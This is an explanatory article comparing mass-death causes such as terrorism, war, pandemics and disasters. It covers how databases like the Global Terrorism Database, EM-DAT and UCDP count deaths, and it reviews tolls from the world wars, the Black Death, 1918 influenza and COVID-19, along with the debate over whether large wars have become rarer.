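# Terrorism compared with pandemics, wars, earthquakes, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes as causes of mass death

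## How deaths from terrorism, war and disaster are counted and compared

Terrorist attacks killed 5,582 people worldwide in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026* (2026). Earthquakes and the tsunamis they caused killed about 227,000 people in 2004, according to the international disaster database EM-DAT (2023). Nearly all of them died around the Indian Ocean on one day in December.

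Terrorism, pandemics, wars, earthquakes, asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes (volcanoes capable of the largest eruptions) are hard to compare, partly because they differ so much in how often they happen and how many people they kill. Terrorists struck 2,944 times in 2025 and killed fewer than two people per attack on average. Very deadly wars and pandemics happen a few times a century. No asteroid large enough to kill millions has hit the Earth in recorded history, and the disaster database EM-DAT, whose records go back to 1900, has only one entry for an object from space striking the ground. Researchers in each field also count deaths differently, so similar death tolls can measure different things.

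### What counts as terrorism

The Global Terrorism Database, which lists more than 200,000 attacks since 1970, is often used for worldwide counts. START, a research consortium at the University of Maryland, compiles it. START's *Global Terrorism Database Codebook* (2021) defines a terrorist attack as the use or threat of illegal violence by a non-state actor to pursue a political, economic, religious or social goal through fear, coercion or intimidation.

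Coders apply this in two steps. Every incident must be deliberate, must involve violence or an immediate threat of it (damage to property is enough), and must have perpetrators who are not acting for a state. It must then meet at least two of three further criteria:

- the perpetrators have a political, economic, religious or social goal, and mere profit does not qualify;
- they intend to coerce, frighten or send a message to people beyond the immediate victims;
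- the act breaks the rules of war, in that it targets non-combatants.

Because an attack has to meet only two of the three criteria, the database includes some attacks with no political goal and some against soldiers. Our World in Data's *The Global Terrorism Database* points out that not everyone would call these terrorism. There is no minimum number of deaths. A planted bomb that fails to explode is included, but a plot that the police break up before the attackers set out is not. The death toll covers everyone who died as a direct result of the attack, including the attackers.

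The exclusion of killings by states matters most when comparing causes of mass killing. In the Rwandan genocide of 1994, soldiers, police, officials and militias allied with the government killed hundreds of thousands of people, most of them Tutsi, in about a hundred days. START's *Background Report* (2011) lists one massacre from that period, the killing of more than 1,100 Tutsi refugees by Hutu militants in a Catholic church, as the deadliest terrorist attack since 1970 other than September 11. Most of the genocide's other victims are missing from the database because the state organised the killing. If START's coders had included them, 1994 would have far more deaths than any other year in the database.

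Nagdy and Roser (2016), in *Terrorism*, report that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defines terrorism by the nature of the act rather than by who commits it. Read literally, this definition could include acts by governments, although RAND's list of key elements mentions only groups and individuals. START's *Frequently Asked Questions* acknowledges that no definition is universally accepted. A definition limited to non-state actors is useful here because it avoids counting massacres by governments twice, once as terrorism and again as war or genocide.

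Some double counting remains. The Institute for Economics & Peace found that 98% of terrorism deaths in 2023 happened in conflict zones, and START acknowledges that its list includes some attacks by insurgents during civil wars. A villager killed by a rebel group may therefore appear in tallies of both terrorism and war, and adding the two would count her twice.

START lost its funding for data collection, so the Global Terrorism Database stops in 2020, and the figure of 5,582 deaths for 2025 comes from a different source, Terrorism Tracker. According to the START codebook, totals from different databases are not directly comparable, and some of the jumps within START's own series (around 1998, 2008 and 2012) may partly reflect changes in how staff gathered the data. The records for 1993 are missing because the index cards were lost. These problems don't affect a comparison between thousands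 of deaths and hundreds of thousands, but they make it unwise to read much into a rise or fall of 20% between one decade and another.

### Disasters, wars and pandemics

A research centre at the University of Louvain in Belgium has run the disaster database EM-DAT since 1988. Under EM-DAT's *Entry Criteria*, a disaster qualifies if it leaves at least ten people dead or missing, affects at least 100, or leads to an emergency declaration or a call for international assistance. Staff publish an entry only when two sources confirm it. The database excludes war, violence and terrorism. In 2023 the staff removed 14 entries for major famines whose main cause was something other than drought.

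EM-DAT's thresholds of ten deaths or 100 people affected are arbitrary. PreventionWeb's *EM-DAT and quantitative analysis* gives the example of lightning that kills nine people in a village of 90. The survivors get by with help from nearby, so the event never enters the database, though a tenth of the village is dead. Such omissions matter when adding up small floods and landslides, which together may do more harm than the famous disasters. They matter much less for mass death, since any catastrophe that kills thousands will pass the threshold of ten. But comparing the *number* of terrorist attacks with the number of disasters is misleading, because an unexploded bomb can count as an attack while nine deaths by lightning do not count as a disaster.

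Most deaths recorded in EM-DAT are either direct deaths, meaning deaths from the event itself, or missing people whom the authorities presume dead. Indirect deaths come later, from the hunger, disease or disorder that the event causes. In a flood, drownings are direct deaths, while deaths weeks later from wells contaminated by sewage are indirect. Indirect deaths sometimes outnumber direct ones, but the reports the Louvain team uses for its figures often leave them out.

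Drought is the extreme case because almost all of its deaths are indirect, and EM-DAT's documentation says the database fails to capture them. *Documenting drought-related disasters* (Below, Grover-Kopec and Dilley, 2007) reviewed the database's drought and famine entries from 1900 to 2004 and found that more than half of all its deaths from natural hazards were drought-related. That share is high because the Louvain team had moved most of the database's famines into the drought category, and those famines had enormous death tolls. But a drought that slightly raises death rates across a large region, without anyone declaring a famine, may leave hardly any deaths in the record.

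War researchers make a similar division. Battle deaths are the soldiers and civilians killed in the fighting by gunfire, shelling or bombs. Civilians killed in massacres are also direct deaths, but researchers often count them separately. Indirect deaths follow when fighting has wrecked farms, clinics and water supplies or driven people into crowded camps. Researchers can't count these one by one, so they estimate them, for instance by asking households who has died and comparing the death rate with the rate before the war. The estimate depends heavily on how accurate the pre-war rate is. A single war can therefore have two valid death tolls, one several times the other, and people often make the mistake of comparing the battle deaths of one war with the total deaths of another.

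With pandemics even the direct deaths are hard to identify. Many victims die without a test. Others die with an infection that may or may not have killed them, and doctors in different countries fill in death certificates differently. Statisticians get round this with excess deaths, the deaths above the number expected had the event not happened:

excess deaths = deaths that occurred − deaths expected without the event

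If a country would normally have 100,000 deaths in a year and has 118,000 in a pandemic year, the excess is 18,000, regardless of the causes recorded on death certificates. The method needs an adequate register of deaths and a credible forecast of deaths in a normal year, and competent teams can disagree about the forecast. It counts both people whom the virus killed and people who died because hospitals were full, and it subtracts any deaths that the pandemic prevented, such as road deaths during a lockdown. EM-DAT is a poor substitute because it covers epidemics less fully and less reliably than most other hazards.

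A pandemic's toll usually includes indirect deaths, while the toll in the Global Terrorism Database leaves them out. This makes pandemics look deadlier relative to terrorism than they would if both were counted the same way. The START codebook mentions the serious long-term health effects of September 11, which the death count does not include. Correcting for this difference could reverse the ranking of two causes with similar tolls, but not when one toll is a thousand times the other.

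### One event or several

The way deaths are divided into events affects the average death toll, the size of the worst case, the time between large events and almost every other measure except total deaths.

Under the START codebook, attacks that are separate in time or place are separate incidents, so four truck bombs that explode almost together in different parts of a city count as four. The September 11 attacks, which most people would call one event, also count as four: the two towers of the World Trade Center, the Pentagon and the field in Pennsylvania. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, a statistical study of attack sizes, uses another database, whose compilers define an event as an attack on one target in one city on one day. The study notes that September 11 appears in that database as three events.

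START put the September 11 dead at 2,997, of whom 2,764 were at the World Trade Center or on the two aircraft that hit it. The worst attack on record therefore killed 2,997 people if September 11 is coded as one event, and 2,764 if it is coded as three. Coding it as four events requires dividing the New York deaths between the towers, and an even split would give about 1,380 each, which is not so far above the toll of the church massacre in Rwanda. The coding rule could strongly influence whether a reader sees September 11 as an unprecedented outlier or as the upper end of a fairly continuous range.

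Disaster databases, by contrast, tend to combine deaths into larger events. EM-DAT records a drought that lasts several years as one event with a start year and an end year, although its public table has a separate row for each affected country. The staff did not always do this consistently. When Below and colleagues applied a single standard to the multi-year and multi-country cases, the number of drought entries fell by 56% while the deaths attributed to drought rose by 20%. Average deaths per entry nearly tripled, although no new droughts had occurred.

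### Return periods and yearly averages

The usual measure of an event's rarity is its return period, the average time between events of at least a given size. The size must be stated, because "once a century" could refer to earthquakes that kill 10,000 people or to earthquakes that kill a million. A return period also doesn't mean that events happen at regular intervals. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, independently of earlier years, its return period is 100 years, but the chance of at least one in any given century is only about 63% (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰).

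Expected annual deaths combine rarity and size. Take each possible event, multiply the deaths it would cause by its yearly probability, and add up the results:

expected annual deaths = p₁d₁ + p₂d₂ + p₃d₃ + …

where p is the probability of an event in a year and d the number of people it would kill.

An event that kills one million people and happens on average once a century has expected annual deaths of 0.01 × 1,000,000, or 10,000. A cause that kills 10,000 people every year has the same average, but its deaths appear in each year's statistics, so a government that tries a remedy can see fairly soon whether it works. A government preparing for the rare event can go decades without such evidence. When the event comes, it may also cause indirect deaths by overwhelming hospitals and food supplies that would have coped with 10,000 deaths.

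The rare event's average toll is also hard to estimate from records. A fifty-year record, about the span of the Global Terrorism Database, has about a 61% chance of containing no such event, in which case the recorded average is zero. If it contains exactly one, the recorded average is 20,000 deaths a year, double the true figure. No fifty-year record can give the right average in this example. Real causes of death produce events of many sizes, and where the sizes follow a power law (a pattern in which events far larger than the typical one are rare but not negligible), much longer records can mislead as well.

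Two other adjustments are common. The first divides deaths by the number of people alive at the time. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 today, but it would have been about one in 1,000 around 1800, when the world had roughly a billion people. The share of world population is the better guide to how hard an event hit humanity as a whole, and it makes older catastrophes look larger. The plain count gives each death the same weight regardless of century. Both are valid, but a ranking of wars or plagues across many centuries can change a good deal depending on which one the writer picks. The second adjustment replaces deaths with life-years lost, the years the dead would otherwise have lived, so a child's death counts for more than a ninety-year-old's.

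### Global and existential catastrophes

A global catastrophe is an event that does serious damage to humanity worldwide, but writers on extreme risks don't agree on how severe it must be. Some require the death of a tenth of all people, which today would be more than 800 million, and others accept far less. Readers therefore need to check which definition lies behind any estimate of the "risk of global catastrophe".

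An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent loss of most of humanity's future prospects. A disaster that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild over a few generations. A lasting worldwide tyranny with no way out could in principle count as existential even if few people died in setting it up. Whether a catastrophe is existential therefore depends not only on the death toll but also on whether the survivors, if there are any, can recover.

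## How many people terrorism and war have killed

### Deaths from terrorism since 1970

Terrorists killed more than 310,000 people between 1970 and 2014, according to a summary of START's Global Terrorism Database by Knoema, a data company. About 140,000 of them died in the thirty years before 2000, or some 4,700 a year. The other 170,000 died in the next fifteen years, or about 11,300 a year. Deaths varied widely from year to year. START recorded a few hundred a year in the early 1970s, around 10,000 in 1984, and fewer than 5,000 a year again at the end of the 1990s. Nagdy and Roser report that attacks were concentrated in Latin America and Asia before September 2001. Between then and 2008, more than a quarter of all attacks took place in Iraq.

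Terrorism peaked in 2014, when START recorded nearly 17,000 attacks and more than 44,000 deaths. Islamic State was then conquering much of northern Iraq, and the jihadist group Boko Haram held parts of north-eastern Nigeria. Security Magazine's *Global Terrorism Increased by 80% in 2014* gives 9,929 deaths for Iraq, the most in any country in one year up to then, and 7,512 for Nigeria. By 2019 START's worldwide death toll had fallen by more than half, to about 20,300. More than a quarter of the dead (5,460) were attackers.

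The Institute for Economics & Peace, whose records begin in 2007, has much lower figures. Its series peaks at 10,882 deaths in 2015, a year later than START's and about a quarter as high. START counts attackers, but that explains only part of the gap, because removing a quarter of its 2014 figure would still leave more than 30,000 deaths. START's coders also don't favour high numbers. *Terrorism deaths*, by Our World in Data, explains that they normally use the lowest credible figure when independent reports conflict and no figure has a majority. The most likely reason for the rest of the gap is that the two teams distinguish terrorism from war differently.

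Joining the two series therefore gives a false trend. Deaths seem to fall by 87%, from START's 44,000 in 2014 to the Institute's 5,582 in 2025. Within the Institute's own series, they fell by 49% from the peak, and 2025 had the fewest deaths of any year since 2007. The total was 8,654 in 2023, including 1,150 from the Hamas attack on Israel, and 7,714 in 2024.

### Where the deaths fall

Five countries had 70% of the deaths from terrorism in 2025: Pakistan (1,139), Burkina Faso (846), Nigeria (750), Niger (703) and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (467). The Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, had more than half of the world total, up from under 1% in 2007. Deaths in Iraq fell by 99% over the same period. Terrorism killed people in 36 countries in 2025, down from 57 in 2015.

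Four organisations also account for 3,869 of the deaths, or about 70%. Islamic State and its affiliates killed the most people. Jamaat Nusrat al-Islam wal Muslimeen (JNIM), an al-Qaeda coalition in the Sahel, killed 1,274, and Tehrik-e-Taliban Pakistan killed 637. Al-Shabaab, which fights mainly in Somalia, ranked fourth by number killed. These attributions are rough because groups often don't claim attacks in war zones and sometimes deny responsibility for the deadliest ones.

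Terrorism killed 57 people in Western countries (1% of the total), up from 15 in 2024. A truck attack in New Orleans and a shooting at Bondi Beach in Sydney killed 29 of the 57. The West's deadliest year since 2007 was 2016, with 194 deaths.

### The deadliest attacks

Statista's *Deadliest terrorist attacks worldwide from 1970 to January 2024* (2024) relies mostly on START's data. Wm. Robert Johnston compiles a separate list of attacks that killed at least 100 people. Both lists rank the same attack first, but they differ in much of the rest.

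| Attack | Attackers | Deaths in Statista's list | Deaths in Johnston's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 11, United States, 2001 | al-Qaeda | 2,960 | 2,993 |
| Camp Speicher, near Tikrit, Iraq, 2014 | Islamic State | 1,700 | absent |
| Church at Musha, Rwanda, 1994 | Hutu extremists | 1,180 | absent |
| October 7, Israel, 2023 | Hamas | 1,139 | 1,194 |
| Sinjar, Iraq, 2014 | Islamic State | 953 | absent |
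| Maiduguri, Nigeria, 2009 | Boko Haram | absent | 780 |
| Mai Kadra, Ethiopia, 2020 | Tigrayan militia | 766 | absent |
| Baga and Doro Gowon, Nigeria, 2015 | Boko Haram | absent | about 700 |
| Badush prison, Iraq, 2014 | Islamic State | 670 | absent |
| Mogadishu, Somalia, 2017 | al-Shabaab | 588 | 587 |

All five attacks missing from Johnston's list took place during a war or a genocide. Islamic State murdered an estimated 1,700 unarmed Shia military personnel at Camp Speicher who were fleeing after the group took Tikrit, according to the Washington Institute's *Putting the Hamas Massacre, and Hamas Denials, in Context*. A compiler could reasonably classify that massacre as terrorism or as a war crime.

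*Hamas’s October 7 Attack*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, explicitly excludes attacks on military targets, attacks within a campaign to take territory, massacres within a campaign of ethnic cleansing, and guerrilla fighting in an active conflict. These rules remove the Rwandan church massacre, so October 7 ranks third by number of deaths instead of fourth. Relative to population, it ranks first among all attacks since 1970, with slightly more than one death for every 10,000 Israelis.

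September 11 killed about 1.7 times as many people as the massacre at Camp Speicher, 2.5 times as many as the one at Musha, and five times as many as the Mogadishu bombing, which ranks tenth. The ten attacks in the table killed about 11,400 people in total, less than 4% of the deaths START had recorded by 2014. Nearly all the rest died in attacks that few people outside the country concerned will remember. The deadliest attack in the world in 2025 killed 120 soldiers at a position in northern Burkina Faso.

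### The largest wars

By contrast, a few enormous wars account for much of the total killed in war. The table gives commonly cited ranges for the death tolls of five of the largest, including deaths from the accompanying famine and disease. The world populations are approximate, especially for the older wars.

| War | Dates | Deaths | World population at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 55–85 million | 2.3 billion | 2.4–3.7% |
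| First World War | 1914–1918 | 15–22 million | 1.8 billion | 0.8–1.2% |
| Taiping Rebellion, China | 1850–1864 | 20–30 million | 1.2 billion | 1.7–2.5% |
| Mongol conquests, Eurasia | 1206–1368 | 20–60 million | 400 million | 5–15% |
| An Lushan Rebellion, China | 755–763 | 13–36 million | 220 million | 6–16% |

On average, the Second World War killed about as many people every four or five hours as terrorists killed in all of 2025.

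The range for the An Lushan Rebellion, a general's revolt against the Tang dynasty, comes from tax registers. They listed about 53 million people in 755 and about 17 million in 764, and the high estimate is the difference of 36 million. But the revolt wrecked the administration that kept the registers. Whole provinces stopped reporting, and many families fled or had good reason to stay off the tax rolls. Most of the missing 36 million may have gone uncounted. Matthew White, who compiles the tolls of historical atrocities, estimated 13 million deaths in his 2011 book, but without a body count, that figure is also a judgement about how far to discount the registers.

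Chinese censuses are also an unreliable guide to how many people the Mongol conquests killed. They show roughly 120 million people in the early thirteenth century, when two dynasties divided the country, and about 60 million at the end of the century, under Mongol rule. Some of that drop came from killing and some from famine, epidemics or bad counting, and historians can't reliably separate them. Further west, medieval chroniclers put the death toll in single cities such as Merv above a million, which is probably more people than lived there. The conquests lasted about 160 years and affected several generations, so dividing all the deaths by the world population at one date makes them look more concentrated than they were.

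Historians estimate the death toll of the Taiping Rebellion, a war between the Qing dynasty and a Christian-inspired movement in southern China, by comparing provincial populations before and after it. Most of the dead died of hunger and disease. Estimates can reach 70 million or more if they attribute the whole population shortfall to the Taiping, although other revolts were under way in China in the same years.

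The ranges for the two world wars are narrower because statisticians have usable censuses for most of the countries involved. The remaining disagreements mainly concern deaths in China and the Soviet Union, and how many famine deaths to attribute to the fighting. The Second World War killed more people than any other war, but the Mongol conquests killed a larger share of humanity, as did the An Lushan Rebellion, even if it killed only 13 million.

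### Deaths from war in 2025

The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, counts direct deaths in what it calls organised violence. The total for 2025 was about 244,600, according to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026). It has three parts:

- about 153,000 battle-related deaths in conflicts with a state on at least one side, including at least 94,700 in the war between Russia and Ukraine;
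- about 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence, meaning the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an organised armed group;
- about 14,500 deaths in fighting between non-state groups, such as Mexican drug cartels.

One-sided violence rose by more than 400% in a year, to its highest level since 1994. The main reason was the massacres in El Fasher, a city in Sudan's Darfur region, after paramilitary forces captured it. Total deaths rose from 188,000 in 2024 to 245,000 in 2025, which PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, ranks as the third-deadliest year since 1989. PRIO's summary describes all 245,000 as deaths in "battle-related violence", which is misleading because almost a third of the victims were civilians killed outside battle.

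The total is about 0.003% of the world's population. Unlike the historical tolls in the table, it leaves out indirect deaths, so it is fairer to compare it with deaths from terrorism. The Institute for Economics & Peace recorded 158,987 of those in the nineteen years from 2007 to 2025. War and other organised violence killed about one and a half times as many people in 2025 alone.

### Whether large wars have become rarer

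Since 1945 no war has come near the scale of the two world wars. The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this period the "long peace", and researchers have argued for years about whether it reflects a real change or luck.

The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for a real change in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). To compare distant centuries, he scaled the death tolls of the worst wars and atrocities to world population. The An Lushan Rebellion came first and the Second World War ninth. He used the figure of 36 million for An Lushan, so the gap between them depends on the tax registers. His evidence for recent decades, yearly counts of battle deaths, is much firmer. The rate fell from about 22 per 100,000 people during the Korean War to less than one in the early 2000s. On the UCDP's figures, it was about 1.9 in 2025, clearly higher than twenty years ago but less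 than a tenth of the Korean War peak.

Pinker's statistical critics mostly accept that battle deaths fell, but doubt that this shows a lower risk of another huge war. Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested this in a 2018 article using data on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He fitted a model in which the average rate of wars of every size stays constant, then used it to simulate many histories. Quiet periods like the one after 1945 occurred often, even though the underlying risk of war never changed. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), Clauset estimates that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last nearly 100 more years before it could be distinguished from chance.

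Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Taleb, who study extreme risks, looked much further back in a 2016 paper, which covered about two thousand years of armed conflicts with at least 3,000 deaths each. Because the records are unreliable, they checked how well their results held up when they varied each war's toll within the range of historians' estimates. They found no trend in the time between large wars. In a short account in *Forecasting* (2020), Cirillo explains that a few decades without a catastrophe prove little because the largest wars have always come far apart. He also compares Gaddis and others, who chose 1945 as the start of the long peace after seeing what came next, to a Texan who shoots at a barn and then paints a target around the holes.

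In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller used records of wars and smaller military clashes since 1816 to measure how often states used force relative to their opportunities to do so. This kept the growing number of countries from distorting the result. After 1945, the rate stayed high until the end of the Cold War, when it dropped. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to grow into enormous ones.

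Whether war appears to have become less deadly can depend on which wars are included and whether deaths are adjusted for world population. Clauset's data cover only wars between states, so they exclude the Taiping Rebellion, probably the deadliest war of the nineteenth century. He estimates that there were about three times as many civil wars as interstate wars over the same years. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) used a dataset that includes civil wars, covering 1816 to 2007. It found no decline in the raw number of people killed per war, but some evidence of a decline from 1947 onwards after adjusting for the growth of world population.

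The risk may still have fallen. Clauset acknowledges that his test, with only 95 wars, could easily miss an improvement. He also accepts that there is substantial evidence of a real trend towards peace, partly from research on what makes states less likely to fight. Pinker's critics have the stronger case on a narrower point, that eighty years without a world war are too few to establish that another has become unlikely. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) sets Pinker's claim beside the UCDP's count of eight conflicts between states in 2025, the most since its data begin in 1946. That count doesn't settle the question either, because most of the conflicts were small and one year is even weaker evidence than eighty.

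The expected annual deaths from war depend heavily on which side of this dispute is right. The two world wars alone average between about 600,000 and a million deaths a year when spread over the years since 1914, several times the direct deaths from all organised violence in 2025. If wars of that size are as likely as they ever were, recent counts greatly understate the danger.

### Where terrorism ends and civil war begins

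According to the Institute for Economics & Peace, 98% of terrorism deaths from 2007 to 2025 were in countries involved in a conflict, the same share as in 2023. The Institute also gives 98% for 2025 alone, although its separate figures for wars and minor conflicts that year add up to 92%. Much of this terrorism looks like war. Ten of the twenty deadliest attacks of 2025 struck army camps, patrols or other troops. In Burkina Faso, soldiers and police were 643 of the 846 dead.

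John Mueller, a political scientist, and Mark Stewart, an engineer, object to counting such deaths as terrorism. In *Conflating Terrorism and Insurgency* (2016) they argue that much of what people now call terrorism would once have been called insurgency or civil war. Islamic State at its height governed cities and fought armies for territory, as rebels in many civil wars have done. Mueller and Stewart put the number of people killed by Islamist extremists outside war zones at a few hundred a year worldwide. The Institute's figures are similar, with just over 500 people killed by terrorism outside countries in conflict in 2016, the worst year, and about 60 in 2025.

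Their objection fits Burkina Faso much better than the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where 447 of the 467 people killed in 2025 were civilians. In September, fighters from an Islamic State affiliate murdered 71 people at a funeral, which was not a battle even though there was a war elsewhere in the province. The 98% figure is based on the countries where people died rather than the kind of attack that killed them, so it exaggerates how much terrorism is really warfare. Counting only civilian deaths as terrorism would remove three-quarters of the deaths in Burkina Faso but keep nearly all of those in the Congo.

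Some deaths counted as war could also be counted as terrorism. In an interview with Arizona Public Radio (2026), Therese Pettersson, who leads the UCDP's work, named both Islamic State and Sudan's Rapid Support Forces as non-state groups that commit one-sided violence. Both the terrorism and the war statistics therefore include Islamic State's killings of civilians, but only the war statistics include the massacres at El Fasher. The *Global Terrorism Index 2026* gives Sudan a score of zero, which means no terrorist incident in five years. Yet a non-state force that massacres civilians for political ends comes close to meeting START's definition of terrorism. If half of the UCDP's 76,500 deaths from one-sided violence counted as terrorism, the terrorism toll for 2025 would be seven or eight times higher.

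Depending on which deaths are counted as terrorism, the total could be anything from about 60 to more than 40,000. The choice has little effect on the total for war, because all 5,582 terrorism deaths equal about 2% of the deaths from organised violence in 2025.

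## How many people pandemics and earthquakes have killed

The Black Death probably killed more people than the Second World War, when the world's population was about a fifth as large. Earthquakes are much less deadly. The worst on record killed perhaps 830,000 people, and only a handful have killed more than 200,000.

### The largest pandemics

The table gives commonly cited ranges for the death tolls of six pandemics. Because HIV/AIDS has lasted more than forty years, the share of people it has killed is calculated using the world population from the middle of that period.

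| Pandemic | Dates | Deaths | World population at the time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plague of Justinian | 541–549 | 15–50 million | 200 million | 8–25% |
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | 75–200 million | 450 million | 17–44% |
| Epidemics in the Americas after European contact | 1492–1600 | 40–70 million | 500 million | 8–14% |
| 1918 influenza | 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 1.8 billion | 0.9–5.6% |
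| HIV/AIDS | 1981 to 2024 | 38–53 million | 6.5 billion | 0.6–0.8% |
| COVID-19 | 2019–2023 | 18–33 million | 7.9 billion | 0.2–0.4% |

The death tolls for the Plague of Justinian are the least reliable. Bubonic plague reached Egypt in 541 and Constantinople a year later, where the historian Procopius wrote that more than 10,000 people a day died at the peak. High estimates extend accounts like his to the whole Mediterranean. In 2019 the historian Lee Mordechai and colleagues looked for traces of a collapse on that scale in papyri, inscriptions, coins and ancient pollen, and found little change around 541. Other historians point to plague DNA in sixth-century graves as far away as Bavaria and England. The DNA proves that the disease spread that far, but it doesn't prove that half the people it reached died.

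Records of the Black Death are much better, at least in western Europe. Bishops kept lists of the priests they appointed to replace dead ones, and landlords recorded which tenants had died. Historians estimate from these sources that plague killed 30% to 60% of Europeans, or roughly 25 to 50 million people. This share may be too high for some regions, because pollen from parts of eastern Europe shows that farming continued without a break. A world total of 200 million requires enormous losses in China, India and central Asia, and historians still disagree about whether plague struck China at all in those years.

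The main uncertainty about the death toll in the Americas is how many people lived there before 1492. Twentieth-century estimates ran from about 8 million to more than 100 million. In 2019, Alexander Koch and colleagues combined 119 regional estimates and put the population at about 60 million, falling by 90% by 1600. Smallpox, measles, influenza and other diseases caused most of the deaths, but war, forced labour and hunger made the epidemics worse, and nobody can separate the causes. Like the Mongol conquests, this was a series of disasters over several generations, so it's misleading to compare its toll with that of a two- or three-year pandemic.

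UNAIDS, the United Nations programme on HIV/AIDS, estimates that the disease had killed about 44 million people over several decades by the end of 2024. Annual deaths peaked at around 2 million in 2004 and fell to about 630,000 in 2024, mostly because of antiretroviral drugs.

### Why estimates for 1918 differ so much

In 1927 the bacteriologist Edwin Jordan estimated that the 1918 influenza killed 21.6 million people. Niall Johnson and Juergen Mueller raised the estimate to about 50 million in 2002 and said the true figure could be twice as high. Peter Spreeuwenberg and colleagues lowered the estimate to 17.4 million in 2018.

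These researchers had no complete, shared set of records to work from, because most people in 1918 lived in places where officials registered only some deaths or none. Doctors had no test for influenza, because scientists did not isolate the human virus until 1933, and many victims died of pneumonia. Britain's colonial government in India recorded deaths incompletely, and estimates for India alone run from about 12 to 20 million. A world total of 17 million would therefore mean very few deaths in the rest of Asia and Africa, unless the Indian toll was about 12 million or lower.

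Researchers have to apply death rates from other places to China and much of Africa. Christopher Murray and colleagues found in 2006 that death rates varied more than thirtyfold among the places with usable records, and that poorer places generally had higher rates. China had roughly 450 million people, so a death rate of 0.5% would mean about 2 million deaths, and a rate of 2% would mean 9 million. Researchers also differ on whether to include the wave of 1920 and on how many people would have died anyway at the end of a world war.

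The figure of 100 million, which appears in many popular accounts, has the least support. Johnson and Mueller reached it by allowing that the records might include only half of the deaths, not by a separate calculation.

### COVID-19 and excess deaths

Governments have reported more than 7.1 million deaths from COVID-19, according to *All-Cause Excess Mortality During the COVID-19 Pandemic in a Rural Area*. The real toll is at least twice as high. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, when governments reported 5.42 million. *Demographic Analysis of Mortality Changes Associated With the COVID‐19 Pandemic in Japan* puts the main estimates for those two years at 14.9 to 15.9 million. *The Economist*'s model, which covers a longer period, gives very roughly 18 to 33 million.

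The WHO's team forecast normal deaths by projecting each country's monthly deaths from 2015 to 2019 forward to 2021. Nearly half of all countries had no usable monthly figures for the pandemic, so much of the world total comes from a statistical model. The model predicted excess deaths in those countries from other information, such as the share of COVID tests that came back positive.

Excess deaths outnumbered reported deaths by 9.4 million, partly because of missed tests, differing definitions and full hospitals. Some people also died at home because they avoided hospitals, and some governments had political reasons to keep the reported number low. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues suggest in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* that the virus directly killed 11 to 12 million people in those two years. If so, about 6 million of the 9.4 million were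 unreported COVID deaths, and far fewer were indirect deaths.

The gap between excess deaths and reported deaths was widest where death registration was weakest. Excess deaths were ten times the reported number in India, 8.5 times in sub-Saharan Africa, and only 1.1 times in the United States.

Estimates of excess deaths in China depend heavily on the forecast of normal deaths. The WHO found slightly fewer deaths than expected there in 2020 and 2021. Yet *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* cites a calculation of more than a million excess deaths a year, reaching over four million by the end of 2022. That calculation used average deaths from 2015 to 2019 as its baseline. Because China's population is ageing, deaths would have risen above that average even without a pandemic, and the method counts this rise as excess. Deaths surged after the government abandoned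 its zero-COVID policy in December 2022. One team estimated 1.87 million excess deaths among people aged 30 and over, but had to work from university obituaries and internet searches.

The newest worldwide figure comes from the Global Burden of Disease study, an international project that estimates deaths by cause. *Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* puts deaths from COVID-19 between 2019 and 2023 at 18.0 million. This figure is meant to count only people killed by the disease itself, unlike an excess-death estimate. The researchers looked for sudden rises in deaths officially recorded under other causes, such as pneumonia. If a rise followed the local COVID death rate, they moved the deaths to COVID-19, as *Burden of 292 causes of death and life expectancy decomposition in Iran* explains. The total exceeds the WHO's mainly because it covers two more years.

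Based on the ranges in the table, the 1918 influenza pandemic killed between two and twenty-five times as large a share of humanity as COVID-19 did. Madhav and colleagues describe it as orders of magnitude worse relative to population, but they compare the highest estimate for 1918, about 5% of humanity, with only the reported deaths from COVID-19, which were 0.08%. The difference in life-years lost is greater than the difference in deaths, because the 1918 influenza killed many adults between 20 and 40, while most people who died of COVID-19 were old.

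### How often large pandemics happen

Two teams have tried to estimate the yearly chance of a severe pandemic, one from historical records and the other mainly by simulation.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, assembled records of large epidemics over the past four centuries. They measured each one by its intensity:

intensity = deaths ÷ (world population × duration)

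An epidemic that kills a million people in one year has twice the intensity of one that kills a million in two years. The team first estimated how often new epidemics of any size began, which varied widely from period to period. They then estimated what fraction of epidemics exceeded a given intensity, which stayed much the same over the four centuries. Multiplying the two gives the yearly chance of an epidemic above any chosen intensity.

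The chance of a pandemic with an impact like that of COVID-19 is about 2% a year, according to Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*. At that rate, the chance of at least one such pandemic within 25 years is about 40%. Marani and colleagues estimate that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza would occur on average once every 400 years at today's rate, with a 95% range of 332 to 489 years. They add that the yearly chance of extreme epidemics could as much as triple in the coming decades, because people are disturbing more wild habitats and catching more diseases from animals.

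The method assumes that old records are reasonably complete, which is doubtful for seventeenth-century Asia or Africa. It also uses outbreaks that people fought without effective medicine. A modern vaccine might prevent most of the deaths, although aircraft can now carry a virus around the world in a day. The results are least reliable when they extrapolate far beyond the data. In an earlier conference version, Marani and colleagues estimated that pandemics killing most of the world's population would occur less than 12,000 years apart on average, even if a vaccine arrived after a year. Four centuries of records that include no such pandemic can't support much confidence in that estimate.

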